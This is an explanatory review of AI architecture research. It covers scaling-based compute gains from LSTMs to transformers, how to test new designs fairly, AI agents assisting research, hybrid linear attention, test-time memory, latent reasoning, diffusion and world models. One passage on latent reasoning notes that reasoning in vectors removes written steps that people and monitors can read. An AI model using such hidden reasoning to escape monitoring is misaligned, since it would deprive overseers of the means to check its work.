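When the exponents u and v are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, so a small laboratory and a large one get the same proportional saving from the new method. When v is larger than u, B's loss falls faster as compute grows, so the gain keeps rising.

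### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-studied change of architecture is the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers, which led to today's language models. Before 2017, many leading models were LSTMs, which read tokens one at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. No single component reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. The best way of normalising the numbers inside the network reduced it by a factor of 1.87, a better optimiser by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding each token's position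 by 1.44. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

The researchers then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The reducible loss fell with compute as 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTMs and 86.2/C^0.093 for the transformers. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a gain of about C^0.28/4,200, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, a transformer without its main post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093.

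The published figures for this case differ enormously because they refer to different scales:

| Gain | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9-fold | LSTM to modern transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | Curves fitted to runs in this range |
| 29-fold | The same change, at a loss of 4.4 | Fitted curves, probably extended for the LSTM |
| 77-fold | LSTM to transformer, at 2017 training budgets | Extrapolated |
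| 352-fold | LSTM to early transformer, at 2023 training budgets | Extrapolated |
| 3,360-fold | All the changes considered, at 2023 training budgets | Extrapolated, with one estimate from other studies |

The 29-fold figure is uncertain because it relies on extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the lower loss, but the largest LSTM was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The larger figures extend the curves much further, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 would become 485 or 35,860, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged.

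When a gain grows with scale, its size also depends on which architecture's compute is the starting point. According to the fitted curves, a modern transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using roughly 370 times less compute, while an LSTM would need roughly 3,600 times more compute to match a transformer trained with that same amount. Both numbers come from the same two curves, so a claimed gain for a new design means little without the starting point.

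The experiment could have favoured the LSTM because each passage was only 128 tokens long, and attention should help most with recalling distant text. It could also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens and the researchers deliberately left out later improvements to it.

Other evidence suggests that such a change in slope is unusual. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 in which changing the architecture or optimiser barely altered the scaling exponents. A 2021 study of speech models, however, found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. Most new designs will therefore probably shift the loss curve without changing its slope, so a claim to have changed the slope needs stronger evidence.

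Researchers also disagree about how much rare changes of architecture have mattered. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and the better balance of parameters and data that Chinchilla introduced. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains mostly to the accumulation of many small improvements. A smooth historical trend cannot settle the disagreement, because if one design's advantage over another grows with compute, and compute grows steadily, measured progress will rise smoothly even if nobody invents anything further. But Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data quality and included no innovations after 2023, so they may have missed many of the small improvements.

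### What a 29-fold gain is worth

A gain can be converted into the years of compute growth that would have the same effect. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, then:

years = ln f / ln g

The table uses the two growth rates from Nesov's forecast, before and after spending levels off.

| Gain | Compute growing 3.55 times a year | Compute growing 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.5 years | 2.1 years |
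| 7.9-fold | 1.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 29-fold | 2.7 years | 10.0 years |

The same invention is worth almost four times as many years of compute growth after the slowdown. This supports part of the common forecast, since a new architecture would stand out much more once developers could no longer get the same improvement by waiting for a bigger data centre. But other methods would stand out just as much. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. A tenfold gain would be worth nearly seven years at the slower rate, and the shift did not require replacing the transformer.

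A steeper slope brings a further benefit after the switch, but only if compute keeps growing. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute cuts an LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and a transformer's by 19%. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would rise by about 42% a year if compute multiplied by 3.55 each year, but by only about 10% if it multiplied by 1.4.

### Why equal loss can hide different abilities

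A compute-equivalent gain measured by loss shows that the new design reaches a given loss with less compute, but not that it can do anything the old one couldn't do with more. Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between loss and general intelligence unclear, and this uncertainty matters more when comparing models with different structures.

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide a large difference on a few of them. Suppose 1% of tokens can be predicted only by remembering a detail from much earlier in a document. If one model's loss on those tokens is 5 and another's is 1, that gap changes the average by only 0.04. The second model could be slightly worse on everything else and end up with the same overall loss, yet be far more useful to someone reviewing a long contract. A design can also lower its loss by predicting common phrases a little better without gaining any useful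 ability.

Gundlach and colleagues mention that the gain has no finite value if the old method levels off before it reaches a certain level of performance, because no amount of compute will then let it match the new one. The claim that a missing ability *needs* a new architecture implies that the old design levels off in this way. A gain of 29, or even 3,360, would not establish that. Researchers would have to show that the old design stops improving on the task no matter how much compute it gets, how it is trained or what outside help it has.

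### A test procedure

A convincing comparison has to deal with at least seven problems:

1. Tune the old design as carefully as the new one. Gundlach and colleagues first tried a small LSTM with published settings for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Its loss was 6.5. Without dropout it was 5.9. On their fitted curve, that gap is equivalent to about eight times the compute, as much as the whole gain they measured at small scale. They then tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes for each design, but they still could not rule out that better settings for the LSTM exist.

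2. Use the same data and the same way of splitting it into tokens. Estimates of the irreducible loss range from 1.68 to 2.01 on different collections of web text. That difference of 0.33 is about twice the improvement that a thousandfold increase in compute would bring from Chinchilla's budget. A laboratory that changes its architecture and its data together can't tell which one helped.

3. Train several sizes, each with a sensible balance of parameters and data. An influential scaling law from 2020 recommended too little data for large models, partly because the researchers had tested small models and left some parameters out of the count. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following it at 2023 budgets would have wasted a factor of 3.7 in compute. A new design may need a different balance from the transformer's, so copying Chinchilla's could make it look worse than it is.

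4. Fit the exponent, then predict the loss of a larger model before training it. The curves for the LSTM and the transformer fit the data very closely, with statistical errors of at most 0.001 in the exponents. That precision applies only to the range tested, and a successful prediction at ten or a hundred times the compute would be much better evidence.

5. Measure time and cost on real chips. A design that needs half as many operations but runs at a third of the speed will take 1.5 times as long. LSTMs suffer from this because they process tokens in sequence, whereas AI chips do best when they can process many at once. Software matters too. FlashAttention, a more efficient way of carrying out attention, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. A new design usually starts without years of such work, so a poor first result on speed may be fixable.

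6. Compare the finished models on useful tasks. Give both designs the same reinforcement learning and tools, and compare them once at equal compute and once at equal loss. The first comparison shows which is the better purchase. The second shows whether the new design has abilities that its loss doesn't reveal.

7. Have another group repeat the work. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips and released the code, so a university could check them. Large runs are much harder to check, because few organisations can afford them and those that can seldom publish the results.

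A new component also needs testing as part of a complete recipe, because the parts of a recipe are adapted to one another. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from four changes made to the transformer since 2017 and expected a 3.55-fold combined gain, but measured only 1.33-fold. The optimiser Adam, for example, helps transformers, but most leading LSTMs used other optimisers. A good design that needs its own optimiser can therefore do badly when tested with settings chosen for the transformer.

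### Why a better design may look ordinary when small

Laboratories usually try ideas on small models and scale up only those that look promising. This works well if an idea's gain is the same at every scale, but it can reject the best idea if the gain grows with scale.

Suppose a new design merely equals the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its gain then grows as quickly as the transformer's did over the LSTM:

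| Training compute | Gain over the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.28 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.52 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.9 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 48 |

A gain below 1 means the new design needs more compute than the old one. At 10¹⁹ FLOP it needs about twice as much, so most researchers would drop it. But at the scale of recent leading models, it would need 48 times less compute than the old design.

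The remedy is to look at the trend across sizes as well as the result at each size. Here the gain nearly doubles at every step, and this pattern is visible before the new design overtakes the old one. But small errors in tuning can create a similar trend, and small experiments can't show that the trend will continue for another five orders of magnitude, so someone has to pay for a larger test.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue that limits on compute could make new designs harder to discover as well as less rewarding to use. The effect should be weaker if compute merely grows more slowly. The 2024 training system in Nesov's comparison could in principle perform 10²⁰ operations in about one second, and 10²⁶ in under two weeks. After a slowdown in 2030, large laboratories would have far more computing power than that. They could run many medium-sized tests and some very large ones, if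 they were willing to take the chips away from products. Smaller groups would find it harder to prove that an idea worked.

### Whether AI can do the searching

AI can already improve algorithms when a program can score the results. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to code, tests each version automatically, and builds on the highest-scoring ones. Genewein and colleagues list faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and better circuits for production chips among its results. In both cases, AI improved something used to build AI, but neither result is a new architecture.

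An automatic search can also score an architecture by training it and measuring its loss. Keeping the compute for each score low means training a small model, whose loss may not predict how the architecture performs at larger scale. A search that tested the design in the last table at 10¹⁹ FLOP would discard it. The search could instead fit the slope of loss against compute for each candidate, but that requires several training runs per candidate and careful tuning of each run.

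Much of this extra work is routine, and agents are getting better at it. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents can complete without help 79% of the tasks they are given in monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those in launching runs. In the same research, agents succeeded at 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, so they don't measure how much of the whole research process AI could handle.

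OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

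These are recollections from a few employees of a company that sells Codex, and the public doesn't know whether any of the ideas concerned architecture. Even so, they are the most direct public evidence that AI now helps design its successors. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close checking.

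METR's investigation of Anthropic, also from November, supports the same conclusion. According to findings quoted by thezvi, staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

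Claims about individual productivity are less reliable. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet METR estimated that overall progress had only about doubled. Some of the gap may come from bottlenecks such as waiting for experiments, and some from staff overestimating the benefit. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help them.

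Choosing which ideas to test appears to be AI's main weakness. A third-party summary titled *METR* describes an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, which METR estimated would take an experienced engineer several days to a week to think of, build and test. Its predecessor had found two. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident about its conclusions.

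Because good ideas are rare, poor judgement leads to many wasted tests. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement, and a small experiment detects 80% of real improvements but also passes 5% of the useless ones. About 62 useless proposals will then pass for each good one, and each needs a more expensive test. An AI that produces ten times as many proposals of the same quality will also produce ten times as many false leads. Better judgement and cheaper medium-scale tests would each help more than a larger supply of ideas.

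The sceptics in Sarma and colleagues' review doubt that current systems could "invent the architectures that would" reach AGI. After the mathematical results of 2026, it is hard to argue that AI systems are generally unable to contribute new ideas, and OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that they can also do so in machine learning. But there is still no public example of an AI conceiving a major new architecture and proving its value at scale without people directing the work, and the sceptics could be right about this kind of invention for some time.

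But people can conduct the search with AI's help. They invented the transformer without language models, and researchers today can hand over to AI much of the coding, tuning and monitoring that a fair test requires. METR saw no shortage of experimental compute or algorithmic ideas at Anthropic that would halt progress in the following 12 months, although it was not confident in that assessment. If compute growth later slowed, large tests would probably become the scarcest part of the search, and judgement about which designs to test would matter even more.

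## New designs for attention, memory and reasoning in language models

Several alternatives to the standard transformer have already moved from small experiments to large models. Most still predict text and change only part of the network, usually attention. Each addresses a particular limit, such as the computation that long inputs require or the inability to keep learning, and most involve a trade-off.

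### The cost of attention

When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers from it: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies the new token's query by the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A prompt of *n* tokens therefore needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

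The layer also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache that grows in proportion to the context length. Dubach estimates in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 320 gigabytes for this cache at a million tokens, more than most single chips can hold.

### Linear attention and state-space layers

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. It leaves out the step that turns comparisons into weights adding up to one, which lets the layer do the remaining multiplications in a different order. Instead of comparing a query with each earlier key, the layer adds every key and value to a single matrix, S, and multiplies the query by that matrix. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) gives the two steps for token *t*:

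write: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

read: oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Here k, v and q are the key, value and query, and o is the output. The product kvᵀ is a table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. Reading with a query that matches an earlier key returns that key's value, plus some of every other value whose key overlaps with the query. For example, if two keys of length one overlap by 0.3, reading with the first returns the first value plus 0.3 times the second.

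This interference grows as the memory fills. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each memory in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, is a 128-by-128 matrix. Such a matrix can hold at most 128 keys that don't overlap, and recall gradually worsens as more are added.

Later designs manage the same space better. The delta rule first reads what the memory already returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference from the new value:

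Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The number β sets how much of the difference to write. If β is 1 and the key has length one, the memory will then return exactly the new value for that key, so the update replaces the outdated entry instead of adding a second one to it. Many designs also have a forget gate, which multiplies the memory by a number between 0 and 1 at each token. With a constant factor of 0.99, less than 1% of an entry would remain after 500 tokens, so a gate frees space but favours recent text. Kimi Delta Attention, the version used in Kimi K3, combines the delta rule with a separate gate for each row of the matrix.

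State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba models, came from a different branch of mathematics but work in much the same way. They also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and the current input determines how much of the old state to keep. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) groups both kinds together because each keeps the computation per token constant by sacrificing recall. The reduction in computation matters only for longer inputs. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention became faster than full attention from about 8,000 tokens.

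### Why these layers recall exact details less well

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared linear attention with full attention by training models of about 340 million parameters that differed mainly in their attention layers. In the test text, 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier in the same text, so a model could predict them by looking back. On these tokens, the loss of four linear designs was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than that of full attention, while on all other tokens the difference was at most 0.04.

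A gap of 0.2 on 1.7% of tokens raises the average loss by only about 0.003, so the average losses here are nearly equal even though the abilities differ. The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85, when a rare token had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token.

Part of the weakness is unavoidable. *KDA+* (2026) cites a proof that no fixed-size memory can reproduce arbitrary inputs word for word. A memory of *b* bits has only 2ᵇ possible states. There are more possible long texts than that, so some different texts must leave the memory in the same state.

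Lindqvist and Orvieto found, however, that their language models were using far less memory than they had. In artificial tests, the number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its memory. At that rate, a single layer of the size in their language models should be able to recall about 3,600 pairs. One such layer, trained directly on the task with 4,096 pairs spread over 16,000 tokens, recalled 3,442.

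Training on ordinary text does little to teach a model this skill. For the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences within a passage and gave more weight to predictions that depended on distant text. Together, these changes closed the gap on distant repeated pairs but made general language modelling slightly worse. The researchers had not changed the network, so much of its apparent structural weakness came from training. However, the full-attention model in this comparison had only standard training and might also have improved with the same changes.

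### Hybrids of linear and full attention

Most developers who use linear attention keep some full-attention layers to look up exact details. To find out how many are needed, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters for *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They combined six kinds of linear layer with full attention, in linear-to-full ratios from 24:1 to 3:1, and tested purely linear models. General language ability hardly changed with the ratio, but recall improved markedly as the share of full attention rose. The researchers recommend three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. The best linear design on its own did not always make the best hybrid, which is another reason to test a component inside a complete model.

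Using three linear attention layers for every full attention layer cuts both the growing cache and the quadratic part of the computation by about 75%. Total computation still grows quadratically with context length, but the quadratic part starts to dominate at much longer contexts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use this pattern. The largest has 397 billion parameters, and 15 of its 60 attention layers use full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

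The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens, and its model card lists 69 linear attention layers and 24 full attention layers. Moonshot AI had first tested this hybrid design on a smaller scale. In 2025, the Kimi Team reported in *Kimi Linear* that its hybrid outperformed full attention in matched tests on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

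Moonshot AI estimates in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. By the conversion in the previous section, that gain is worth about 0.7 years of compute growth at 3.55 times a year, or 2.7 years at 1.4 times a year. The estimate covers the combined effect of linear attention and changes to the data, the training and other parts of the network. One of those changes lets each layer select which earlier layers to draw on, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) credits it with a 1.25-fold gain in compute efficiency. Moonshot AI says that K3 still performs worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were the strongest closed models when K3 was released.

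Hybrids also make it harder to reuse earlier processing. When many requests begin with the same text, a company can process that text once and reuse the stored result. With full attention, it can reuse that result up to any token. A linear layer keeps only its latest memory, so the company has to save copies at chosen points. SemiAnalysis reports that one widely used serving program saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Because of these copies, the memory needed for linear attention grows with the context in practice, though far more slowly than for full attention.

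### Sparse attention and mixture-of-experts

Sparse attention keeps the full cache but compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest form, a sliding window, covers a fixed number of recent tokens. It uses a constant amount of compute per token, but information outside the window can reach the model only indirectly, through other layers or tokens. More flexible versions score earlier tokens with a method that needs little compute, then apply attention only to the highest-scoring ones. They can reach the whole context, but they may miss a relevant detail if its score is too low. SemiAnalysis lists recent versions of the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax among those that use sparse attention.

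Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation that large models need. They divide part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then store more knowledge without doing much more arithmetic per token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. The computers that run it still need enough memory for all the parameters, and training has to keep the router from sending too many tokens to the same few experts. Mixture-of-experts is already standard practice. Dubach reports that more than 60% of the leading models released in 2025 used it.

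### What response times suggest about closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' designs, but outsiders can measure how long the models take to respond. In September 2026 Epoch AI timed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Pricing had suggested a difference between the companies, since OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

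The researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, made from public-domain books, and asked for the single word "OK". They turned reasoning off and measured the time until the first token of the reply, most of which a model spends reading when the prompt is long. A unique number near the start of each prompt prevented the companies from reusing earlier work on the text that followed. The researchers sent long and short prompts in random order, so that a busy period would not distort one length more than another. They then fitted this curve:

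time = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The coefficient γ measures how strongly the curve bends upwards, as it should if full attention takes up much of the time. Epoch AI later added three newer OpenAI models.

| Model | γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 11.7 | – |
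| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt increases GPT-5.6 Sol's processing time by 0.14 seconds if the prompt has 100,000 tokens and by 0.32 seconds if it has a million. For Sonnet 5, the increase is about 0.13 seconds at either length. Epoch AI concludes that full attention plays a much smaller part in how Claude models process long prompts. The evidence is strong for Sonnet. Opus's processing time also seems to grow almost linearly with prompt length, but its timings were so noisy that the interval around its estimate includes the value for GPT-5.6 Terra.

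Sonnet's curve may even be flatter than a three-to-one hybrid would produce. If Sonnet were otherwise like GPT-5.6 Sol, replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers would leave γ at about 2.6, twice the top of Sonnet's interval. But the two models could differ in size, hardware and much else, so this comparison is only suggestive. The timings can't distinguish linear attention from sparse attention or sliding windows. A company could also flatten the curve without changing the model, for example by assigning more chips to longer prompts.

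The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, whose γ is 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's. It takes about a second longer than GPT-6 Sol on prompts of 50,000 tokens but about two seconds less on prompts of 850,000. A new attention design or a change in how OpenAI runs the model could explain this. If the cause was a new design, OpenAI changed the architecture between two closely related releases and users saw only a different response time, so people watching for new architectures could miss such a change.

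### Memory that keeps changing during use

Longer contexts can partly make up for models not learning after release. Epoch AI points out that if costs still grew linearly with context length at several million tokens, an agent could keep much more of its history in the prompt. But the model would not retain that history once it was no longer in the prompt.

*Titans* (2025), from Google, adds a small neural network that changes its own parameters as the model reads. In the delta rule, the memory is a matrix and each update is one step of training. Titans applies the same idea to a network with several layers, which can store more complicated associations:

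1. The model computes a key and a value from the current token.
2. The memory network predicts the value from the key.
3. The model measures its surprise by how much the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the error.
4. It adjusts the parameters accordingly, taking recent surprises into account and letting old content fade.

In *Titans*, ordinary attention over a short window handles recent text, and a separate set of parameters, fixed after training, holds general knowledge about the task. The design worked on contexts of more than 2 million tokens. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, the original paper's results were hard to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unclear.

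Titans memorises a text, but it doesn't build up lasting skills. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, explains that what the model learns typically does not carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared. If the memory were never cleared, new material would gradually overwrite the old, much as retraining can damage a model's earlier skills.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce forgetting by updating different parts of a network at different speeds. In a transformer, the contents of attention change with every token, while the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, do not change after training. The paper replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, for example one every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. Fast blocks adapt to new material, while slow blocks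 still hold what the fast ones have overwritten. The fast blocks also start from values learned at the slowest level, so lost knowledge can return to them.

In one test, models learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the prompt. A standard model translated much worse than when it learned each language separately. A model with three extra levels of memory almost matched the standard model's results from separate learning. Instead of training from scratch, the researchers converted existing Llama 3 transformers, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens.

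A complete architecture called Hope combines these blocks with a version of Titans that learns how to update itself. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0 on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer. But it was much worse at exact recall. When asked to find one of several marked items in 16,000 tokens, Hope succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 61% for the transformer. A version that kept full attention and changed only the feedforward blocks also reached 61%, so the most practical form of the idea may be a modified transformer.

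These experiments are far from demonstrating a system that improves over months of work, as an employee does. They cover a few languages and classification tasks, and the design's inventors ran them. In one version of the design, the faster memories reset at the end of each context. Lasting learning would require the slow blocks to keep changing after release, and longer tests would have to show that errors and damage to older skills don't build up.

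### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

A language model that reasons in text has to turn each step into a token before it can continue. This is slow, and a single token can't record several half-finished ideas at once. Latent reasoning instead passes vectors (lists of numbers) through the same part of the network repeatedly and produces text only at the end. This repetition is also another way around the depth limit of a single pass, because it gives the model more successive steps without adding layers.

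BDH-CQ, from the start-up Pathway, is a recent example. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are badly suited to dealing with time and learning from experience. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested the system on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the system must apply to a new grid. BDH-CQ works in three stages:

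1. It reads the examples one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, S, while its parameters stay the same.
2. It turns the new grid into a set of vectors, H, and repeatedly computes a new version of H from the previous one and S.
3. It converts the final version of H into an answer.

With only 150 million parameters, BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (29.5%) with two attempts at each. At the lowest setting for internal computation, it solved only 21%. The researchers calculate a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds of chip time at $3 an hour. The nearest comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, solved 34.2% at $0.040 per puzzle. BDH-CQ was about 57 times cheaper, or about 11 times cheaper after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

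This cost comparison overstates the architecture's advantage. The figure for BDH-CQ covers only rented hardware, while OpenAI's price also covers its other costs and any profit. Luna is a general model, but Pathway trained BDH-CQ only on puzzles of this kind. In a test of effort settings, the paper also gives a second cost for the same score, $0.00265 per puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ only about three times cheaper than Luna at the reduced price. The score is also far from the best. Dubach notes that OpenAI's o3, a much more expensive model, reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI.

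In further tests of whether BDH-CQ can apply a rule beyond its examples, it correctly applied newly defined colour substitutions in all 96 cases. After seeing examples of sorting up to four bars, it sorted five almost perfectly but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. A larger model or better training might fix this, but Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't easily test it. Engdahl and colleagues report that an independent audit reproduced the main score, but the auditors are also co-authors of the paper.

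There is little evidence from larger models. The paper reports early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters and says they follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but gives no data. Even if that holds, it would suggest that the saving stays roughly constant as models grow. Published results for other latent designs cover larger models than those for BDH-CQ. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Latent reasoning also makes models harder to oversee, because it removes the written steps that people and monitoring systems can read.

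### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with hidden or scrambled text and restore many tokens at once over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. This could make them much faster, and it lets them use the words on both sides of a gap. Dubach describes LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters that matched a Llama model of the same size, and Google's Gemini Diffusion, which produced 1,479 tokens a second. Both date from 2025, when the best diffusion models were still well behind the leading left-to-right models. LLaDA changes how the model learns and writes but still uses a transformer, which shows that a new paradigm doesn't need a new architecture.

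### Whether this is a new paradigm

| Design | Largest model with published results | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid linear attention | 2.8 trillion parameters | Architecture |
| Memory at several speeds | 8 billion | Architecture, and the paradigm if learning lasts |
| Latent reasoning | At least 3.5 billion | Architecture and the way the model reasons |
| Diffusion | 8 billion or more | Paradigm |

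Language models already use new architectures in the literal sense. Three quarters of Kimi K3's attention layers don't perform the operation that defined the transformer in 2017. Developers introduced these changes gradually, while progress was speeding up, and kept most of the rest of the recipe. Genewein and colleagues would count this as evolution of the current paradigm, and that is the better description. The changes reduce the computing resources needed for long contexts and large models, which matters a great deal in practice, but they don't add an ability the transformer fundamentally lacked.

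Hope comes closest to showing an ability that transformers lack. It scored 100% at determining whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, while a transformer answering directly scored 46% on one test set and 0% on another. But a transformer can also solve this problem by writing down intermediate steps, so the result shows that Hope has a more convenient method for this task rather than a new ability.

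Learning that lasts after release would be a larger change, because it would alter how a system acquires its skills as well as how it stores text. Developers could still introduce it gradually, starting with a few slowly changing blocks in an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues converted ordinary transformers instead of replacing them. Current evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that progress requires a single breakthrough in architecture, although no one has yet shown that these memory designs work in a leading model.

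## Systems that learn from observation, action or program search

Most new designs for attention and memory still learn from text, but some researchers think a system needs a different source of knowledge. Yann LeCun wants it to learn mainly by watching the world, while Richard Sutton and David Silver, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, want it to learn from the results of its own actions. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, wants it to search for explicit programs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects someone to discover a brain-like learning algorithm that needs very little computing power, and he fears the consequences.

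### World models

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Many world models generate video, so they have to predict every pixel. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), instead predicts an encoding, a set of numbers that summarises the scene. Much of any scene is unpredictable, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A model that predicts pixels has to guess those details anyway, but an encoding can leave them out and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving ball.

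Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large system of this kind that they built with LeCun at Meta. Its first stage of training uses only video and still images:

1. The software cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into encodings.
3. A predictor estimates the encodings of the hidden blocks.
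4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target encodings. Training reduces the difference between the estimates and these targets.

The encoder could make this task trivial by giving every clip the same encoding, but that encoding would be useless. Taking the targets from a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder helps prevent this.

The researchers trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video. Its performance also improved with scale. Increasing the dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 point, and enlarging the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added another 1.5 points.

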